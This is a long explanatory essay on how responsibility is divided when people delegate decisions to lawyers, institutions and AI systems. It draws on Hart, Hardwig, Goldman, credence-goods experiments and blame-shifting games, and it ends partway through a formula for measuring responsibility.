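# Outsourcing responsibility: how people hand decisions to specialists, institutions and AI systems

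## What can and cannot be handed over with a decision

Delegation is giving another person, an organisation or a machine the task of making a decision, or of doing the work on which a decision rests. Patients delegate to doctors, shareholders delegate to directors, and a growing number of people now delegate to AI systems. Whoever hands over the decision is the principal, and whoever or whatever receives it is the delegate. Lawyers, economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied delegation, and much of their debate is about what happens to responsibility. People usually have good reasons for delegating, but sometimes they do it so that somebody else will take the blame. Whether that works depends on what "responsibility" means, because the word covers several things and not all of them transfer with the decision.

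The owner of a firm with twelve employees might want to know whether she may lawfully dismiss a driver who missed many shifts over the winter, some of them because he was ill. She could ask a lawyer, who reads the contract and the attendance record and writes back that she may. She could follow a personnel manual she bought years ago, under which the office manager sends three written warnings and then a letter of dismissal. Or she could type the facts into a language model, an AI system that generates text in response to text, and get a confident reply within seconds. Suppose the answer is yes each time, but wrong because the law protected the absences for illness. The driver has lost his job and wants to know who is responsible.

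### Hart's sea captain

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, showed in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that asking who is responsible can mean asking several different questions. He illustrated this with a story about a ship's captain, X, which Karin Boxer reprints in her chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, labelling each use of "responsible". As captain, X was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, a duty that came with the post. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacities a person needs before anyone can hold him to account. He had also behaved irresponsibly, which is a comment on his character. X always maintained that the winter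 storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths.

Changing the story shows that these senses of responsibility can occur separately. A storm can cause a shipwreck, but it has no duties. X would have had a duty to his passengers even if the voyage had ended well. If he had really been insane, he might have caused the wreck without deserving blame for it. Boxer also repeats Hart's point that saying a living person *was* responsible for something is about causes, while saying that she *is* responsible is about liability. Someone who says that the software was responsible for an error may therefore be right about the cause, as X might have been about the storms, but that doesn't settle who has to pay.

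Later writers have divided the list differently. The philosopher Nicole Vincent distinguishes six senses of responsibility, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) sets out along with her account of how they depend on one another. Any event has many causes, so causing something is never enough to make a person responsible for the outcome. There is reason to single that person out only if they had a role with duties attached. Liability comes after responsibility for the outcome, as when an employer wrongfully dismisses an employee and may have to pay damages, which is the blog's example.

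Hart's list still has a gap. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, follows the philosopher J. R. Lucas in complaining that accounts like Hart's focus too much on blame, when people who ask who is responsible often just want to know whom to ask "why?". For Gardner, responsibility in its basic form is the ability to give an intelligible account of oneself as someone who acts for reasons. He thinks there are only two ways to do this. A person can justify the act by claiming that it was right, all things considered, or excuse it by conceding that it was not but claiming good reason to be in the state of mind, such as fear or confusion, that led to it. The account does not have to succeed, so someone with a feeble excuse can still answer. The kind of answerability that matters for delegation is the duty to give such an account to the people a decision affects.

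So the driver's question contains five separate questions: who caused the dismissal, whose task it was to get the law right, who has to explain the dismissal to him, who has to compensate him, and who deserves blame.

### What happens to each when the task moves

Delegating a decision adds causes of the outcome without removing any. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which builds on Hart's list, uses a test that lawyers call NESS. Under this test, something is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for it. The lawyer's letter, the rule in the manual and the language model's reply all count as causes. But so does the owner's part in every version, because she either signed the letter of dismissal or adopted the procedure under which her office manager signed it.

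The task itself can be handed over, but it can get lost in the process. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, lists three ways, taken from earlier work, in which assigning tasks goes wrong: nobody has the task, two parties have it, or nobody has told the person who is supposed to have it. The personnel procedure is prone to the first failure. The owner assumes that the office manager checks for protected sick leave, the office manager assumes that whoever wrote the manual took care of it, and nobody checks. Porter and colleagues would add that a role has to be achievable for the person in it, and an office manager with no legal training probably cannot judge which absences the law protects.

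The difference between a task and a duty becomes important when the delegate is a machine. In the framework of Porter and colleagues, an AI system can have tasks but not moral or legal duties. The owner can therefore give the language model the job of reading the law, but she cannot give it her duty to treat the driver lawfully. Some duties could not be handed even to another person, if Boxer is right that every normal adult has a standing responsibility to see that her own actions meet the requirements of morality. That responsibility does not come with a particular office, so she cannot transfer it by handing over an office.

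A person who hands over a decision remains answerable for it, and a human delegate becomes separately answerable too. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which treats responsibility as a relation and recommends asking to whom a person is responsible. The lawyer owes the owner an explanation of his opinion, and she owes the driver an explanation of the dismissal. If she tells the driver "my lawyer said I could", she is offering an excuse in Gardner's sense, which is about as good as her reasons for trusting the lawyer, such as his qualifications and his having seen the whole file. "It was in the manual" is a weaker excuse if she cannot find out who wrote the rule or whether it is still current. If she says "the AI said I could", she needs a reason for having believed that reply on that question, and its confident wording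 gives her little reason. She can ask the language model to defend its answer, but the defence is only more output from the same source. David Leslie, a professor who gave evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, said that AI systems stand in for people who think and act, without the mechanisms of accountability that come with people.

The law decides who is liable, so the owner's intentions hardly matter. The driver's claim is against his employer, the firm, however the owner reached her answer. Delegation can, however, create a second liability alongside the firm's. According to Porter and colleagues, negligence in common-law countries requires that one party owed another a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. A careless lawyer may well meet these conditions, but he owes the duty to his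 client, so the owner might recover from him some of what the firm has paid the driver. The law can also multiply liability deliberately, as when it makes employers answer for wrongs their employees commit (vicarious liability). A language model cannot be liable, since no legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons. If the owner used one and has a claim at all, it is against a company, and much will depend on the contract.

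Delegation does affect blame, but indirectly, by changing what the principal can foresee. Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she was a cause of it, could have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a duty, or of the care and respect that people owe one another. An owner who gives a competent lawyer the full facts has little reason to expect a mistake, so most of the blame for one goes to the lawyer. If she didn't tell him about the illness, the blame returns to her. An owner who relies on a language model while knowing that such systems sometimes make things up could have foreseen the error. If a company had sold her the system as a dependable legal adviser, some of the blame would go to the company, but in neither case would any go to the program.

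The legal half of that last claim is a fact about current law, which legislatures could change. The moral half is a philosophical position that Porter and colleagues describe as dominant, and they base it on AI systems being unable to choose not to act as they do. Anyone who doubts that humans can choose in this sense will want a different reason, and philosophers have proposed several, including that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. Ordinary people do not seem to share the philosophers' view. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes an experiment about bail decisions in which participants attributed tasks and obligations much more to humans than to AI systems, but attributed cause, blame and liability (which the experiment phrased as a duty to compensate) to both about equally. This result concerns people's opinions and does not give the driver anyone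 new to claim compensation from, but it suggests that an owner who blames the machine may persuade some people.

### Advice, tools and abdication

Someone who asks a lawyer a question may be taking advice or delegating. The owner is taking advice if she reads the lawyer's reasons, weighs them against what she knows about the driver and could end up disagreeing, so the judgement remains her own. If she looks only for the yes or no at the bottom of the letter, she has delegated the legal question, even though she still signs the dismissal. The test is whether she uses her own judgement in a way that could catch the lawyer's mistakes before they affect the decision.

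Using a tool is different again. When the owner works out the driver's final pay on a calculator, she specifies the operation completely and knows what would count as a wrong result. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems differ from typical tools because they produce outputs without complete instructions for doing so, which makes those outputs harder to predict.

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to continue a text, one word or piece of a word at a time, and then train it further so that its continuations serve as useful answers. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to take actions as well as write. The model's output triggers a web search, an email or a change to a file, the result goes back to the model as new text, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. In the owner's firm, an agent might draft the letter of dismissal,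 send it and take the driver off the payroll. Training can push a model towards true answers, but a sentence that cites an invented employment statute can still be as grammatical and sound as confident as one that cites a real statute. A fluent output that states something false, or cites something that does not exist, is called a hallucination. Systems that look up sources make some of these errors less likely, but the owner still cannot tell from the wording of a reply whether it contains one.

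Abdication is handing a decision over without keeping any means of noticing failure. The owner can keep such a means without redoing the lawyer's work, for example by meeting the driver before the letter goes out to hear what he has to say, or by having a lawyer look through the manual once a year. If she does nothing of the sort, she will learn that the procedure is faulty when somebody sues her. People can drift into abdication while sincerely saying that they are responsible. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a study of self-driving cars in which respondents overall accepted responsibility when operating the vehicle. Yet the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take back control. An owner who says "of course it's my decision" and never opens the file is in much the same position. The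 finding about taking back control concerns what respondents intended to do, however, so it is weak evidence about behaviour in an emergency.

### Moral outsourcing

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who has led AI ethics work at Accenture and Twitter, coined the term "moral outsourcing" for placing ethical decisions, and the responsibility for them, on something outside oneself, typically an algorithm. In one of the term's two uses, a person escapes a moral decision by letting something else make it. If an owner asks a lawyer whether she may dismiss a driver who has been ill, the lawyer can answer the legal question, but whether she ought to dismiss him is a separate moral question. If she treats the lawyer's yes as settling both, she has outsourced the moral decision, perhaps without noticing.

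In the other use, people blame a technology afterwards for what its makers or users did. Chowdhury's example is the anger at machines for "taking" jobs, when companies decided to replace people with them. She thinks the way people talk about AI encourages this. In P&G Signal's *human intelligence at the core* (2023), she objects to calling an AI system "him" or "her" because, she says, such language moves responsibility away from people. She compares AI to a car, which is not responsible for a motorway pile-up. An essay on AIhub also objects to describing a system as a moral agent merely because it operates independently.

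Kenan Malik's *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (2023) applies the idea to policing. It begins with the case of Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man whom police in Georgia arrested in November 2022 on Louisiana warrants for two thefts in New Orleans. Facial recognition software can propose a match between two faces, but in this case people treated the match as grounds for an arrest.

Chowdhury's car comparison rightly implies that we cannot blame an AI system, but it is less helpful for deciding whom to blame instead. A driver knows fairly well what a car will do when she turns the wheel, whereas the users and developers of an AI system often cannot foresee a particular output. Porter and colleagues accept that responsibility is harder to trace with AI than with older technology. They still regard any talk of transferring moral duties to an AI system as illegitimate, and they warn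 that people and institutions can use such talk to play down their own part.

### Two reasons for asking

None of this shows why the owner asked. She may have wanted a better answer than she could work out herself, or one that took less work, or she may have wanted someone else to hold responsible if things went wrong. Often she will want both, and a lawyer's letter serves both purposes, so the fact that she delegated is poor evidence for either motive. Better evidence comes from situations where the two motives would lead people to act differently, such as when people pay for a delegate that is no more accurate than they are, or stop delegating once nobody can see who made the decision. Timing can also be evidence. An owner who has already decided to dismiss the driver, then looks for a letter that says she may, is probably not after accuracy. She probably does want an accurate answer if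 she asks before deciding, mentions the illness without prompting and would keep him on if the answer were no.

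## Why people rely on specialists, and when that is reasonable

An owner who sincerely wants the right answer still has to explain why she took the lawyer's word for it, since she has not read the statute and might not understand it if she did. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that people who tried to think for themselves on every subject would end up with worse beliefs than people who deferred to experts. He therefore rejects the standard set by Kant, who made thinking for oneself one of his three rules for avoiding error and by whose standard the owner has done badly.

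### Hardwig's argument for deferring

Hardwig begins by observing that he believes many things without having the evidence for them. He believes, for instance, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and a good deal of it is accessible only to people with long training.

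Hardwig's next premise is that a person can have good reasons for a belief without having the evidence for it herself. Suppose the lawyer has studied the law on sick leave and the owner has good reasons to think so. She then has good reasons to believe that the lawyer has good reasons to believe the dismissal is lawful. Hardwig thinks this is enough to make her own belief that it is lawful rational, even if she could not do the research, judge its quality or follow the lawyer's explanation. Otherwise, he points out, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

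The argument so far only permits her to defer, but Hardwig thinks rationality usually requires it. The lawyer has looked into the question and she has not, so her judgement is less reliable than his. She can raise objections, but only someone with his training can tell whether they are any good, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. On this view, a patient whose doctors disagree should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up a little.

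Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper on charmed particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the physicists know their result only as a group.

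Hardwig argues that the lawyer's opinion gives the owner evidence that the lawyer knows what he is talking about, but not that the dismissal is lawful. This seems doubtful. If lawyers who have studied a question usually get it right, learning what one of them thinks should change how likely she thinks it is that the dismissal is lawful, and most people would call that evidence. Hardwig expected this objection and replied that most of his argument survives it, which seems correct. Deferring to the lawyer can be reasonable whether or not his opinion counts as evidence that the dismissal is lawful.

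The limits Hardwig sets on his argument matter more in practice. It covers only questions on which there is evidence, and he had earlier treated moral reasoning as a dialogue between presumed equals. So it supports deferring to a lawyer on the law, but not handing moral decisions to someone else. A layperson may also refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for his colleagues. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig admits that she has no rational way to choose between them. She can suspend judgement, or choose and admit that her reasons have little to do with the truth.

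### Judging an expert from outside

The main objection to relying on specialists is that a layperson cannot tell a good specialist from a bad one, and Hardwig partly concedes this. She might expose an obvious fraud by asking the right questions, but to confirm a suspicion that her doctor is incompetent, she would generally need to know what doctors know. She could ask other doctors, but then she is relying on them too. Hardwig adds that even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than her own, but that helps little if the person she picks is not an expert at all.

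The best-known reply is *Experts* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. He takes the hard case of a novice who must decide which of two supposed experts to believe when they contradict each other, and examines five kinds of evidence she might have.

Someone deciding which of two lawyers to trust can listen to their arguments. She will not be able to check many of their statements, and she will find it hard to judge how well the evidence supports their conclusions. But if one lawyer answers every point while the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject any better.

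She can count how many other experts take each side. Goldman's warning here is about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them tell her no more than the guru alone. He proves the point with Bayes's rule. When the novice learns that expert X believes a claim H, she should multiply her odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

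When she learns that Y believes it too, she should multiply again by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

If Y believes everything X believes, both probabilities in this last fraction are 1, and her odds don't change. The same holds if Y follows X only 80 per cent of the time, provided he is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Suppose, for example, that a lawyer accepts a true claim 80 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent of the time, and that the owner starts at even odds. If one lawyer says yes, her probability that the claim is true rises to 80 per cent. A yes from a second, equally good lawyer raises it to about 94 per cent if he worked independently, but leaves it at 80 per cent if he copied the first lawyer's answer.

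In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that it is often a bad idea to decide by counting how many experts hold each view. But he denies that dependent opinions never add anything, and he thinks Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. One ordinary kind of case seems to support him. If people chose to follow a guru because he had been right before, the size of his following is some evidence about his record, even if they now only repeat what he says.

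A layperson choosing between two experts can look at their credentials, or ask other experts to rate the two. Goldman treats this as another form of agreement, because a professional body certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. A law degree is therefore informative if the examiners know the law, but a certificate from a worthless discipline may look just as good to an outsider. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that much of the mental health profession had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

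She can ask who stands to gain. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to fund work on their most promising drugs, but a gap that large is a good reason to find out who paid. An outsider will find it much harder to see a bias that a whole field shares.

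Finally, a novice can look at experts' track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence. She cannot say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people do not. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Once a novice has identified a few real experts in this way, she can also put some trust in the people they train and recommend. Goldman acknowledges that track records do not always help, and gives the example of a juror, who has no chance to look up the records of rival expert witnesses.

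A track record also requires that somebody eventually finds out whether the expert was right. The owner will learn that her lawyer was wrong about the driver if the driver sues. If he doesn't know his rights and leaves without complaint, she will still think the lawyer's record is perfect.

### Specialisation and what it costs to coordinate

The economic case for relying on specialists is about output. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994), Becker and Murphy assume that all workers start out with the same abilities and become productive at a task by investing time in learning it. Someone who covers fewer tasks can learn each of them better, so a surgeon who operates every week outperforms a doctor who operates now and then. Output per person, B, therefore rises with n, the number of specialists who divide the work between them, and with H, the general knowledge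 available to them. But the cost per person of fitting their work together, C, rises with n as well. That leaves each person with a net output of

y = B(H, n) − C(n),

and it pays to keep dividing the work until a further specialist would add as much to the cost as to the benefit.

Becker and Murphy use paediatricians to illustrate the limits of specialisation. Most paediatricians do not specialise in a single childhood disease. They would know more about it if they did, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Despite this inconvenience, specialists exist for diseases that take a great deal of knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer and liver disease. Growth in knowledge also encourages specialisation, because it increases the benefit of dividing the work further. Probably no more than 15 per cent of physicians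 were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent in the United States by the time Becker and Murphy wrote.

They wrote partly against Adam Smith, who thought the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation. Market size does matter. Garicano (2009) found that the share of lawyers working in firms that specialise in one field rises with the size of the market, other things being equal. A small town may not have enough dismissed drivers to support an employment lawyer.

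Part of the owner's coordination cost is telling the lawyer everything relevant, when she may not know what is relevant. If she leaves out the illness because she considers it private, his better knowledge of the law is of little use to her. Becker and Murphy also count conflicts of interest between principals and their delegates among these costs. Such conflicts are hard to police when only the delegate knows what the principal needs.

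### Services the buyer cannot judge

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. A car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that people therefore keep worrying after paying the bill. A mechanic can cheat by doing too little to fix the fault (undertreatment), doing more than the car needs (overtreatment), or charging for work he has not done (overcharging).

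Evidence from real markets suggests that buyers' knowledge affects what they buy. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may also be healthier or dislike surgery, and the figure cannot separate these explanations from the effect of knowledge.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment in which 936 students traded in groups of four sellers and four customers over 16 rounds. The game resembled a market for car repairs. Each customer was equally likely to need a small repair or a large one and did not know which. A small repair cost the seller 2 points and a large one 6. The seller posted a price for each, and the customer decided whether to do business. If the customer declined, each got 1.6 points. If the customer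 agreed, the seller learned which repair was needed, then carried out either repair and charged either price. A sufficient repair was worth 10 points to the customer, and an insufficient one was worth nothing.

The experimenters then switched four conditions on and off in every combination, which gave 16 versions of the game:

- Under liability, a seller could not provide an insufficient repair.
- Under verifiability, a seller could not charge for a repair other than the one provided.
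- With reputation, customers could recognise the sellers they had dealt with before, but did not learn how those sellers had treated anyone else.
- With competition, customers could compare the prices of all four sellers and choose.

Standard theory assumes that everyone is rational and selfish. It predicted that the market would collapse with none of these in place, and that either liability or verifiability would be enough to make it work perfectly. Verifiability was supposed to work through prices. A seller who charges 6 for the small repair and 10 for the large one makes a profit of 4 points either way, so has no reason to cheat, and customers can see this from the price list.

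The table gives the averages for seven of the versions. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved, and undertreatment is the share of customers who needed the large repair but got the small one.

| Conditions in place | Customers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Customer's profit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
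| Liability | 82% | 84% | impossible | 2.12 |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | impossible | 2.37 |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 0.75 |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 1.21 |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% | 0.94 |

Liability changed the market greatly, while verifiability had almost no effect. Sellers rarely posted the prices that would have removed their incentive to cheat. They most often charged 6 for a small repair and 8 for a large one, which earned them 4 points on the small repair and only 2 on the large one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had earlier recommended that customers ask the mechanic to put the replaced parts in the boot, which proves that he replaced them but not that he fixed the fault.

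Reputation brought in more customers and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent, but it did not make sellers more likely to do the large repair when a customer needed it. Customers averaged 0.75 points, less than half of what they would have had by staying out of the market, and Dulleck and colleagues suspect that being able to recognise a seller made them too trusting. Competition reduced the average price paid from 7.08 to 5.35 points without making sellers more honest. Customers did really well only when the experimenters combined competition with liability, with profits of about 4.5 points.

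The right to sue may not solve the problem outside this game. Liability in the game made it impossible for sellers to provide too little, whereas a real client has to prove her case and may lose. Dulleck and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where courts often cannot establish whether a treatment worked. They also note that sellers in the game always diagnosed the problem correctly. A real doctor who is unsure and fears a lawsuit has a reason to overtreat. Reputation might also work better if customers could hear about one another's experiences. Even with no safeguards, 27 per cent of the sellers provided the appropriate repair in all 16 rounds.

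### What supports trust in experts

Few people could say which of these safeguards protects them when they see a doctor or cross a bridge. The sociologist Anthony Giddens argued in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) that people in modern societies trust whole systems of expertise more than they trust individual experts. Someone who climbs the stairs at home relies, without much thought, on architects and builders she has never met. People meet representatives of these systems only at what Giddens called access points, such as a consultation with a doctor or a flight with a calm and cheerful crew. Those meetings can strengthen or damage their trust in the parts of the system they never see.

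If Giddens is right, the owner's trust in her lawyer is largely trust in the arrangements around him. He needed a licence to practise and can lose it. If his advice was careless, she can sue him, and his insurance will probably cover the damages. She can also ask another lawyer the same question, and his agreement is useful evidence if he looks at the file himself. Her own lawyer also has a reputation to lose. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* quotes the communication scholar Jean Goodwin, who compares an expert's appeal to his own authority to posting a bond, which gives citizens some means to assess him and some reason to trust what he says.

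These supports vary considerably in strength. A licence excludes people who never learned the subject, but it doesn't show that a lawyer read a particular client's file. Judging by the experiment, reputation is probably weakest where the client cannot recognise bad advice. Liability addresses that problem more directly, although it normally covers only careless advice.

### Which of them a language model has

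A language model has no law licence to lose and no insurance. The company behind it has a large reputation, but that reputation depends on all the uses of its product, and a wrong answer about one driver's sick leave is unlikely to reach the newspapers or even the company. The closest thing to a track record is the test scores that developers publish. These are useful for comparing models, but the owner needs to know how often the model is right about questions like hers, asked the way she asks them. She can build her own record for tasks where she can see the results, such as writing spreadsheet formulas, but she mostly can't do this for legal advice.

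Goldman's other kinds of evidence do not help her much either. Fluency is a weak sign that a human witness knows the subject, and no sign that a language model does. Evidence about interests helps somewhat more. A mechanic earns more by finding a fault, whereas an AI company gains nothing if a driver is dismissed. The company does benefit when customers like its answers, and perhaps from using less computing power on each answer, which a customer would find as hard to detect as a skimped repair.

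OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms leave most of the checking, and most of the loss, to the user. OpenAI's terms in force during 2025 warned that output might be inaccurate. They told users to evaluate it before relying on it, with human review where appropriate, and not to treat it as their sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic's terms from the same year told users to confirm outputs independently, and warned that a detailed and specific answer can look accurate when it is not. In the American versions, both companies limited their liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid over a period of at most a year before the claim. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, which would do little to compensate a driver. Consumer law in some countries overrides such limits, and firms that negotiate their own contracts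 may get better ones.

So the strongest safeguard in the experiment, a seller who has to get it right, is almost absent here. Second opinions are still available, and a lawyer's is the most valuable to the owner, partly because the owner can again rely on someone who is licensed and insured and can be sued. How much checking is worth paying for is a separate question.

### Why users of one model share its errors

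Asking the same model again is a poor way to get a second opinion. Everyone who uses a given model relies on the same numbers, which its developer fixed in training. If the model learned a mistake about which absences the law protects, it will tend to repeat that mistake to anyone who asks, though the wording will vary because these systems usually pick their words with some randomness. Repeating a question can therefore expose a random slip, but not a learned error. In Goldman's terms, the repeated answer is about as likely to agree with the original when the original is false as when it is true, so their agreement is almost no evidence that the original is true.

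Human experts are not fully independent either. Goldman thinks it is extremely common for people in one field to be influenced by the same third party, and lawyers read the same textbooks. But lawyers also see different clients and routinely argue against one another, so their mistakes vary more. A model from another company may also offer some independence, but developers train on much of the same public text, so it is safer to count its agreement as less than a full second opinion.

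One advantage of shared errors is that a developer who notices a mistake can correct it for everybody at once, which nobody can do for ten thousand lawyers. Until the developer does, ten thousand employers may dismiss people on the same mistaken ground. Some of those people will ask the same model whether they have a claim, and may well be told that they don't.

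## Delegating to avoid blame

Blame shifting means delegating a decision so that other people will blame the delegate for the outcome, or so that the principal can. An employer who has already decided to dismiss a driver, for example, may still want a lawyer's letter to show people who object. The idea goes back at least to Machiavelli, who advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and grant favours themselves.

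Some firms openly sell the service of taking blame. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes a consultancy that supplies temporary chief executives, who make the painful decisions and then leave, so that the permanent successor can start "untainted by any residual negative feelings toward his or her predecessor". The paper also cites the economist Roland Vaubel, who argued that governments let the International Monetary Fund impose unpopular conditions partly to use it as a scapegoat.

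An advertisement shows that somebody expects customers, but not that the service works. Observing real companies doesn't settle the matter either, because a temporary chief executive usually knows more about rescuing a company than the person she replaces, and may be hired for that expertise. Experimenters have therefore designed games in which the delegate has no special knowledge or skill and saves the principal hardly any work, so that anyone who still delegates must have some other reason.

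### Letting someone else be selfish

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger. Economists call this a dictator game because the recipient has to accept whatever the other person decides. Many people still give something away in such games. In one version, the participants with the money, called principals, divided it themselves over repeated rounds. In another, they chose a delegate to divide it for them and could switch to a different one later. Delegates earned more when more principals chose them, so they had a reason to find out what principals wanted.

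Recipients got far less when delegates divided the money, and in some conditions they got less than 1 per cent of it. Principals could bring this about without asking for it, by staying with delegates who gave little away and dropping generous ones. Principals who used delegates also felt less responsible for the result than those who divided the money themselves, and they judged their own conduct fairer although their recipients were worse off. In Bartling and Fischbacher's summary of the explanation, the principal feels less responsible and the delegate feels that he is just carrying out orders.

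Nobody in this game could punish anyone, so the game provides evidence about what principals do and feel, but not about what onlookers think of them. The owner also worries about what onlookers think, especially the driver.

### Who pays when the delegate is unfair

Bartling and Fischbacher gave the recipients a way to punish the other players. In their game, a principal, a possible delegate and two recipients share 20 points. The fair split gives each player 5 points, and the unfair split gives the principal and the delegate 9 each and the recipients 1 each. The principal can choose a split or hand the choice to the delegate, who must then make it. The computer then picks one recipient at random, who can spend 1 point to take away up to 7 points in total from the other players, divided among them as the recipient likes. After an unfair split, the recipient has to give up her whole share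 to punish anyone. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time.

Recipients stated in advance how many points they would take away as punishment in each situation. When the principal chose the unfair split herself, they took an average of 4.27 points from her and 0.75 from the uninvolved delegate. When she delegated and the delegate chose the same split, they took 3.96 points from the delegate and 1.31 from her. Delegating thus spared her more than two-thirds of the punishment for an outcome that earned her the same 9 points. She still lost more than the uninvolved delegate did in the first case. Bartling and Fischbacher point out that she could have chosen the fair split but did not.

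To test whether principals delegated to avoid punishment, the experimenters ran the game with other participants and no punishment. Only 17 per cent of principals delegated, compared with 56 per cent when recipients could punish. The groups were small (35 and 36 principals), so the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

Delegating was also profitable. Four in ten delegates chose the unfair split, so a principal who delegated could expect to earn

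0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points,

where 0.24 is what recipients took from her when the delegate chose fairly. She could expect 4.80 points if she chose the fair split herself and 4.73 if she chose the unfair one.

Delegation did not make the recipients poorer in this game, however. When recipients could punish, 38 per cent of groups ended up with the unfair split if the principal had to decide herself, and 39 per cent if she could delegate. This is very different from what Hamman and colleagues found, most likely because Bartling and Fischbacher's principals had one randomly assigned delegate and couldn't search for a selfish one.

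They also ran three variations on the game. In one, the principal could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. In another, she could not choose the unfair split herself, so she had to choose the fair split or delegate. In the last, participants played the original game ten times, with new groups in every round. The table shows the average number of points recipients took away.

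| Version | From a principal who chose unfairly herself | From the principal after an unfair delegated choice | From the second player after an unfair delegated choice | Principals who delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 | 56% |
| Delegating to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.68 | 39% |
| Principal cannot choose unfairly | impossible | 1.53 | 2.85 | 78% |
| Ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 | 59% |

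Delegating to a die protects a principal from blame much less than delegating to a person. The principal who used a die still lost about a third less than if she had chosen the unfair split herself. This is odd, since the die has no will and she was the only person who did anything. Whether people treat an AI system more like the die or more like the human delegate is a question for other experiments.

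In the version where the principal could not choose the unfair split herself, delegating was the worst thing she could do to recipients, so it should have made them suspicious. They took slightly more from her than in the original game, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The 78 per cent of principals who delegated in this version cannot be compared with the other figures, because delegating was the only way to get the unfair split.

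Recipients did not learn to blame the principal over the ten rounds either. Their punishments showed no trend, while principals delegated more often, 53 per cent of the time in the first five rounds and 66 per cent in the last five. But players were anonymous and changed groups, so no recipient could find out that a particular principal always delegated. In a small firm, people would probably notice if someone always did this.

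In *Receiving Credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) ran the punishment game online with students in the United States and found the same basic pattern, so it does not depend on one group of Zurich students.

### A measure of responsibility

It isn't obvious why recipients should blame the delegate so much more than the principal. A dislike of unequal outcomes would give them no reason to distinguish between two players who had gained the same amount. A wish to punish bad intentions wouldn't explain why they took 1.31 points from the principal when the delegate was unfair and 0.24 when he was fair, since she had delegated with the same intention either way.

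Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that recipients look at how far each player raised the probability of the unfair split. Let α be the share of principals who choose it themselves, δ the share who delegate, and β the share of delegates who choose it. Before anyone has moved, the probability of the unfair split is

p = α + δβ.

If the principal delegates, the probability becomes β, and if the delegate then chooses the unfair split, it becomes 1. Each player's responsibility is that player's share of the total increase:

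principal's responsibility = (β − p) / (1 − p)

delegate's responsibility = (1 − β) / (1 − p).

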